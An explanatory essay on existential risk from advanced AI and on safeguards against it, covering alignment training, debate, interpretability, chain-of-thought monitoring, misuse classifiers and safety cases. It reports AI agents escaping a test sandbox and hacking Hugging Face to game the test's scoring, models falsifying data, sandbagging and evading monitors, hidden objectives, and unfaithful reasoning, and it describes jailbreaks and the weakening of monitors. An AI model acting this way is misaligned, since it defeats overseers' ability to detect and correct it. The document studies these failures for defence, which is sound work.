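# Safeguards against existential threats from advanced AI, and who should decide when to intervene

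## What an existential threat from AI is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required a human mind, such as writing programs, answering questions or planning errands. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI systems on very large amounts of data. Researchers call the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time frontier AI. Several of these companies are also working towards superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would far surpass the best human experts in most fields. Some of the people who build AI systems believe superintelligence could kill everyone.

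An existential threat is a danger that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. The second category includes futures in which people survive, such as under machine or human rulers they can never remove. The longest-running survey of AI researchers includes a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (reproduced in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

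Most disasters, even terrible ones, are not existential. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance of "catastrophic" outcomes from AI, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Covid-19 exceeded both figures, and humanity recovered. The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and practised forecasters and later scores their accuracy. In the spring of 2026, it asked about an AI disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That is over 800 million people, but the survivors could still rebuild. Aviation became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and engineers fixed the problems they found. Safeguards against existential threats can't rely on that method, because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

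### Three routes

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter. Developers train a frontier system rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and it can pick up aims they did not intend. The research field that tries to prevent this is called alignment. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, argues that such a system could, without malice, treat people as obstacles once they try to limit it or switch it off, according to International Business Times' *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement*. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that an AI would need only four types of skill to kill everyone. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists them as hacking to move between computer systems, persuading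 people to act for it, concealing its thoughts, and planning and coordinating among many copies or agents. People could also lose control without an AI breaking out. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, points out in Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people hand over more power to AI as it automates more of the economy.

In cases of misuse, an AI obeys a user who wants to cause mass harm. The usual example is a person or group that lacks the training to make a pathogen and gets the knowledge from an AI system. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that AI will be able to design "very nasty viruses", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports, though he was describing what an AI might do of its own accord.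 An attack would be existential only if it killed nearly everyone or left the survivors unable to recover, which would be far worse than a terrible epidemic. Misuse can also lead to loss of control, since someone could deliberately release AI agents that nobody can recall.

AI can concentrate power even if every system stays obedient. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that does their jobs would remove that check, and automated surveillance would make it harder for opponents to organise. A government or company might seek such power on purpose, or it might build up gradually as firms automate work for commercial reasons and everyone else loses the bargaining power that labour gave them. The result is existential only if nobody can undo it; past dictatorships ended when rulers died, lost wars or lost their supporters. Yann LeCun, former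 chief AI scientist at Meta, calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger and thinks fear of an AI takeover is overblown, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). A safeguard that keeps powerful AI in a few hands may lower the risk of losing control of it but raise the risk of entrenched power.

Researchers rank these dangers differently depending on the question. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in a survey of 103 AI researchers, run by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as concentrated power, and fewer chose misaligned AI. A larger survey by the research project AI Impacts had a similar result. Around 70% of its respondents had substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, against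 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Both questions are about worries over the coming decades, in which harms short of extinction weigh heavily, so the answers do not show which danger is most likely to cause extinction.

### Recursive self-improvement and time

International Business Times reports that analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, concluded that an extinction threat from AI would develop over a long period, giving humanity time to respond. The main reason to doubt that humanity would have that long is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. In its full form, no humans are involved. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing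 machines. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), he added the condition that the machine remain sufficiently controllable.

Suppose the first successor takes twelve months to build and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The second takes six months, the third takes three, and all of them, however many follow, arrive within 24 months of the start. A safety test that needs four months would be in time for the first two but too late for the rest, and lawmakers would take even longer. The halving is an assumption, and the intervals could instead stay the same or grow if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if experiments have to wait for scarce chips.

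The evidence so far fits partial automation. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system from 2025, proposes and tests changes to itself, including some that make it better at improving itself further. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* rightly cautions that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, but outsiders cannot easily check those results. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% of researchers thought AI could already improve itself recursively and 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*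 reports. Part of that spread probably comes from the survey's definition, which covered AI that needs little human intervention rather than none.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves), records how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds in a given share of attempts. On 20 April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours at the easier standard of 50% success. METR considers any measurement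 above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Mathematics is another marker of AI's progress. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. None of this amounts to an ability to take over. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

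An incident in July 2026 gave the public a small example of what losing control of AI might involve. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in a supposedly isolated environment when they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and outwit it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.

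The incident shows that isolation can fail at a leading developer, that hundreds of agents can coordinate on something nobody asked them to do, and that their owner can miss it for a week. It was not an existential event, because the investigators found that the agents had a narrow motive, mainly to beat a test, and OpenAI could still contain them once it knew. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own AI tools within weeks, so the problem was not limited to one company. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work that summer.

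### How likely is it?

Estimates of the danger vary greatly, and they often measure different things. Some count only extinction, while others include permanent disempowerment or use the looser word "catastrophe". The periods they cover range from ten years to no limit.

| Who | When | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | from 2024 | human extinction | a few decades | 10–20% | International Business Times |
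| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | next decade | over 10% | CBS News |
| Nate Soares, MIRI | 2026 | human extinction | next decade | over 50% | International Business Times |
| Geoffrey Irving | 3 October 2026 | everyone dies | no date given | about 50% | Irving |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | no limit | median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
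| Cybernews survey | October 2026 | AI catastrophe | this century | over four in ten respondents say at least 10% | Alliancy |

Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate of the risk was above 50%, and that he got 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew. Axios reports that he has since told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier AI, claims no precision either. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, he used to say "10 to 90%" because he could not narrow it further, then decided that the honest thing was to give the middle. So his 50% mostly reflects how much remains unsettled, and he does not expect that to change before it is too late to act. LeCun also calls every figure a wild guess, but he puts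 the danger well below that of a nuclear holocaust.

AI Impacts published the newest large survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before most of the progress described above. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. AI Impacts had invited 19,874 researchers who publish at leading venues, and about one in ten replied. According to Portfolio, people at the frontier companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median on TVW as "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", although the question also counts outcomes in which people survive without power. The Cybernews survey is more recent but had only 103 respondents.

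All of these numbers are judgements. An insurer can calculate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but there is no such record of civilisations that built superintelligence. The forecasts are also almost impossible to score. If humanity survives, that outcome is compatible with both a 10% and a 50% estimate of the risk, and if it does not, nobody will be left to compare them. Consulting forecasters with a good record on other questions does not resolve the uncertainty, because in an earlier tournament such forecasters and the domain experts differed roughly tenfold on existential risk, as Kauk notes. Among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0 to 70%.

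Agreement would not prove much either. When Kauk asked 241 AI language models the same question in November 2026, their answers had a median of 10% and varied far less than people's do. He thinks the models were probably repeating what humans had written, including the published surveys.

The figures are still useful as evidence that many informed people cannot rule the danger out, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk of death from a plane or a drug. But the figures do not settle how to respond. When the AI Impacts survey asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. That split reflects two questions that probabilities cannot settle: what would keep systems more capable than today's from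 doing irreparable harm, and who gets to decide when to act.

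## Safeguards built into AI systems

Developers can build some safeguards into an AI system through the data they train it on, the behaviour they reward and the checks they run while it works. Most of these methods are meant to prevent loss of control, and a few are meant to prevent misuse. They do little to stop power from becoming concentrated, which can happen even if every system obeys.

### Training a model towards intended behaviour

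Developers first train a frontier model to predict text, using a vast body of writing. They then show it examples of the behaviour they want. Next, in a method called reinforcement learning, they have it attempt many tasks, score the attempts and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. People can't score millions of attempts by hand, so a second model often does it, using written rules or what it learned from human judgements. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out the company's rules for how its models should behave. Developers hope that a model will learn habits that carry over to situations nobody thought to include in training.

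*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes how training can fail to make a model do what its developers intend. The score used to train the model usually misses part of what they intend, so the model can learn to score well without doing what they wanted. Training data also never covers every situation, and a model that behaves well in familiar situations may pursue something else in a new one.

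OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's new flagship model in September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents and had both models redo the final step in a simulated workspace. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's as severe, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object, for example because the agent deleted data without asking. In mock workplaces full of traps, Astra caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

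OpenAI also imitated the conditions behind the Hugging Face break-in by giving the models extremely hard hacking puzzles and planting an easier but forbidden route to the answer in the surrounding equipment. At its highest effort setting, Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. But AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and Astra took malicious action against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500. Astra often wrote that the environment might be a simulation, so AISI could not tell whether it would treat real targets the same way. Even so, the 12% rate suggests that Astra holds back in fewer situations than OpenAI's closely related test implied.

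Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, caught Astra falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo did not treat such low rates as substantial evidence either way, because Astra so often wrote that it was being tested. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of its Claude Fable 5 model as very low and reported nothing newly concerning in Opus 5. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, objects that most of the evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

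A model that behaves well alone may also behave worse in a group. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents. A group carried out the Hugging Face attack, so testing agents one at a time leaves out an important setting.

### Automating the repair of known failures

If AI systems start to build their successors, human researchers may be too slow to align each new one. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) presented an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one type of rule evasion in other models with little human help. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tried the idea on ten problems. Eight were flattery, deception, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, invented facts, concealed uncertainty and reward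 hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored). The other two were jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injection (instructions planted in material that an agent reads).

For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, chose a method and wrote it up, then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see what the others had tried but not the test questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. The experimenters rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

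The score measured how much of the gap to perfection a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 85% would have closed 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero instead of the 53% an ordinary average would have given it. This discouraged the agents from learning the quirks of one test.

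Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that automated research agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Their leading methods also improved all ten behaviours on a benchmark they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Anthropic's comparison with people needs more care because it sets the agents' best methods against the average human proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. The study's 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. For these reasons, Chen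 and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

Their most relevant experiment for recursive self-improvement used a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, to align a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 reached 72% after Anthropic's full process.

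None of this shows how the method would perform on a failure nobody has noticed, because the agents work by improving a score and nobody can score an unknown failure. If a model has eleven dangerous tendencies and its developers can measure only ten, agents could nearly eliminate those ten and leave the eleventh untouched. They could even make it worse, since Chen and colleagues note that fixing one failure can aggravate another. In the Opus experiment, they rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten measured behaviours. That rule can't cover unmeasured behaviours, and the failure that matters most for extinction may be one that first appears in a system capable of acting on it.

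A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of the reported results came from this cheating. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent could tamper with the evaluation.

### Judging work that people can't check

Nobody will have an answer key, like those used for benchmarks, to check a new scientific theory or a million-line program that a superhuman system writes. If developers reward work for looking right, they train the system to make its work look right even when it is wrong, which could hide the early stages of a loss of control. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls the study of how to align models smarter than people "scalable oversight".

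The simplest method is AI-assisted review, in which one model criticises another's work and a person weighs the criticism. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested it in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Reviewers preferred a model's critique to a human's in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also reported some bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead reviewers who relied on them.

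Debate trains a model by having it argue against a copy of itself. Geoffrey Irving, the former AISI scientist, proposed the method with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei in *AI safety via debate* (2018). The two copies argue for different answers to the same question, and a human or a weaker model picks the winner, which earns the reward. Say one copy claims that a huge program is secure and the other points to a flaw in line 40,212. The judge then has to check only that line rather than the whole program. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent.

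Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Debaters could read a long story, while judges saw only the arguments and quotations. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. These results are encouraging, but the stories contained a correct answer that the debaters could point to. In harder subjects, a dishonest debater may build an argument so long that its opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified this problem in experiments with human debaters in 2020. Debate also fails if both debaters share a mistaken belief, since neither will challenge it.

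Other researchers study whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. They have a weak model label the training examples, then measure how close the strong model comes to its performance with correct labels. If the weak model scores 60, and the strong one scores 80 with correct labels and 75 with the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75%. Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that human researchers recovered 23% of such a gap in seven days and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days. Computing these percentages requires correct labels, which experimenters would not have for superhuman work, so they could mistake a failure for a success.

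### Looking inside a model

A model with bad aims can still behave well, so interpretability researchers study the model's internal workings. A model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer. Researchers can record the activations while a model tells the truth and while it lies, look for a pattern that separates the two, and build a small detector, called a probe, for that pattern. They can also strengthen or weaken the pattern to see if the model's behaviour changes. These methods could reveal a system that intends to escape control but shows no outward sign of it.

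In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its own training and to conceal that aim. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Searching the training data also helped the successful teams, so the result does not show that interpretability alone would have been enough. All four teams also knew that there was a problem to find.

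In tests of its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly found internal patterns associated with concealment and rule-breaking while the model did something forbidden, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of this, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the model's system card. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals but did not consider the remaining risk negligible.

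Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI uses probes. The probes scan a model's activations for suspicious patterns, and reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents read the whole record and decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through this system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, so a live case from September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

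A probe can find only a pattern that someone has thought to look for, and the label researchers give it is an interpretation. A pattern they call "concealment" may also appear when a model writes a spy novel. More capable models could represent the same idea differently. If developers penalise a model whenever a probe fires, they may teach it to avoid the pattern rather than the behaviour. Interpretability would give strong assurance only if researchers could account for everything in a model that influences its dangerous actions, and they are far from being able to do so.

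### Reading a model's written reasoning

Most frontier models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. A monitor, usually another AI model, can read it and raise an alarm if it contains a plan to deceive or sabotage. This monitoring is one of the main safeguards now used against loss of control. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes it as potentially far more effective than watching only actions and answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing companies and AISI called it promising but imperfect, and warned that changes in how developers build models could destroy it.

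The method works only if a model needs written reasoning for any dangerous task and cannot shape that reasoning to mislead a monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave reassuring evidence on the second condition, but Astra made that evidence out of date six months later. OpenAI's test pairs a question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain words. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared reasoning texts of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

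Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and AISI's tests suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch.

Even without instructions to hide anything, Astra's reasoning also gave monitors less information than Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When its reasoning was long, most of the difference disappeared. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. It almost never got past a highly sensitive monitor that could see its actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so the danger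 may be limited for now to tasks it can do without much reasoning.

OpenAI released Astra because its alignment tests had improved, and it regards alignment rather than monitoring as the main protection. But some of the evidence for better alignment came from monitoring. The monitor that gave Astra half as many severe flags as Sol in coding tasks relied on the models' written reasoning, so part of the improvement could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. The test with the forbidden hacking target does not have this weakness because it measured what the models did.

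Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that Astra's "looped" design, in which the model runs data through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything, alarmed several safety experts. They worried mainly that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the design did not cause the jump in Astra's control over its reasoning. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traced the problem to several sources. Better basic training and some design changes help models work without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over it. The researchers expect monitoring to get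 harder as models become more intelligent.

AISI has reached a similar view. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in May 2026 to assess how oversight might change. By December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its own tests showed several properties that monitors depend on were weakening.

A model's written reasoning can mislead even when it is long. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A hint can influence the written steps without being named in them, so some of that reasoning may have been less misleading than the figures imply.

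In a newer AISI test described by Exame, a monitoring model missed 19% of Astra's violations when it saw only a record of Astra's actions, and 51% when it could also read Astra's full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI gave neither the number of cases nor an explanation, and in other experiments the reasoning helped monitors find problems they would have missed. Astra's justifications may have led the monitor, a later model from the same family, to classify violations as acceptable. Developers would be safer if they used monitors from different families and had some of them review only the actions.

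### Keeping dangerous knowledge and help from misusers

To prevent misuse, developers can try to keep a model from learning the most dangerous material. They search the training documents for key terms, run the matches through a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), remove those it labels dangerous and train a new model on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues used this method to filter out material on biological weapons, training models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The filtered models performed normally on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand.

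Filtering is especially useful for open models, which anyone can download and retrain, because a user can't recover knowledge the model never learned. But when O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, so a model with a search engine could look it up. A very capable model might also work out the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering would be harder still for hacking, since the skills for attacking software overlap heavily with those for writing and repairing it.

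Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests. Users get around refusals with jailbreaks, so many companies add classifiers that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested such a system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote down which content was allowed and which was forbidden, had a model generate many examples of each, and trained the classifiers on those. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic opened a version to the public, four participants got through all eight levels of forbidden questions. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any question.

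Other systems have improved as well. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, about 40 times as long. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. OpenAI reports similar progress against prompt injection. In an outside test with up to 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against Sol.

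A safeguard that stops most attacks may be good enough for fraud, where each failure does limited damage, but it is less reassuring when a single success could start a pandemic. If every attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Companies can lower that figure by closing suspicious accounts, but only while the model stays on their servers. Someone who steals a model, or downloads an open one, can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. A model's owner can do the same, so these methods offer little protection against a company or government that wants AI's help to seize power.

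### Designs meant to be safe by construction

All the methods so far try to correct or contain a system that might develop its own goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but pursue no goals. One part would generate theories that fit the available data, and another would use all those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Companies could use it to guard an ordinary AI agent. It would estimate the chance that each action the agent proposes would cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

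The calculation weights every theory by how well the evidence supports it:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose one theory has 90% support and puts the risk of an action at 0.1%, while a rival has 10% support and puts it at 20%. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. A guard with a 1% limit would block the action, but would allow it if it used only the likelier theory. Combining the theories makes the system cautious when it is uncertain, which is desirable when harm would be irreversible.

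The 2025 paper proposes such a system but does not demonstrate one at frontier scale. No computer can consider every possible theory, so a trained model would have to approximate the calculation, and its errors could be largest in unfamiliar situations. People would also have to define harm well enough for the guard to recognise it. A user could also turn a goalless predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and then taking that action.

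*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an approach that aims to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can inspect. For a program that controls a pressure tank, the world model would describe the physics of the tank, and the specification might require the pressure to stay below 10 bar. The verifier would have to prove that the program keeps the pressure below that limit for every possible sensor reading, a much stronger guarantee than testing a few thousand readings would give.

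The proof covers only what the world model includes. If the model leaves out engineers, and the program could persuade one to open a valve that raises the pressure, the tank could explode even though the proof is valid. A general-purpose AI that talks to millions of people would need a model of human behaviour and society, and a mathematical definition of unacceptable harm. Nobody has either one accurate enough to support a guarantee against extinction. The approach is more promising for narrow systems such as industrial controllers, or for software and mathematics, where computers can already check proofs.

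### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Threat addressed | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Loss of control, some misuse | OpenAI: 34 severe flags for Astra in 54,218 coding tasks, 73 for its predecessor | Good behaviour may not carry over to new situations |
| Automated repair of failures | Loss of control, some misuse | Anthropic: agents closed 26–96% of the gap on ten known failures | Needs a benchmark, so it can't target unknown failures |
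| AI-assisted review and debate | Loss of control | Khan and colleagues: debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% | Flaws that neither debater can find or explain |
| Interpretability | Loss of control through hidden aims | Marks and colleagues: three of four teams found a planted aim | Finds mainly what researchers know to look for |
| Reading written reasoning | Loss of control | OpenAI: can be far more effective than watching actions and answers alone | Newer models need less written reasoning and control it better |
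| Filtered training data | Misuse | O'Brien and colleagues: models resisted retraining on 300 million tokens | Users can supply the missing information |
| Refusals and misuse classifiers | Misuse | Sharma and colleagues: successful jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4% | One success may be enough, and thieves or owners can remove them |
| Scientist AI | Loss of control, some misuse | A theoretical proposal | Approximation errors, and users can turn it into an agent |
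| Guaranteed safe AI | Loss of control, some misuse | Computer-checked proofs in software and mathematics | No adequate model of the world or definition of harm |

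## Testing, safety cases and outside inspection

Other safeguards apply to the developer rather than the model. Some require a company to show that its system is safe enough before going ahead, and others let outsiders check the company's claims. These safeguards matter because much of the evidence on how frontier models behave comes from the companies that sell them.

### Building a safety case

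A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain already requires safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The main claim specifies what is safe, for which use and for how long. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones that, if all true, would establish it. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results. A good safety case also lists its assumptions so that critics can challenge them.

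Suppose a company wants a new model to write code and run experiments for its AI researchers for six months. It claims that this work will not lead to a catastrophe. Its biggest worry is that the model might secretly plant a flaw in its successor, for instance by altering the training data so that the successor shares its hidden aims. The company could build its case like this:

| Argument | Evidence | Assumption |
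|---|---|---|
| The model is very unlikely to attempt sabotage | It behaved well in alignment tests | It behaves the same way when it thinks nobody is testing it |
| Monitors would catch nearly every attempt | In trials where the company told it to plant flaws, monitors missed 5% | It tried its hardest in the trials |
| Research will not outpace the safety checks | Models have improved at a steady rate | The rate will not jump within six months |

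If the company puts the chance of attempted sabotage at 2%, and its monitors miss 5% of attempts, the chance of undetected sabotage is 2% × 5%, or 0.1%. But a model that was trying to sabotage its successor would have a reason to do badly in the trials, so that the company underestimated it. If the monitors would miss half of its real attempts, the risk is 2% × 50%, or 1%, ten times higher. More trials would not easily fix this, because a model that holds back in one can hold back in the next. The assumption that the model tried its hardest is therefore the hardest part of the case to support. In OpenAI's tests, when GPT-6 Astra was told to hold back, it sometimes did so without being detected.

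The speed of research is easier to measure, but people still disagree about it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Reviewers can therefore accept a safety case's conclusion while rejecting one of the steps leading to it. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's policy sets one threshold at the point where AI makes models improve twice as fast as they did before it contributed much to research. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October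 2025 as before, but after eleven weeks of investigation the 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two.

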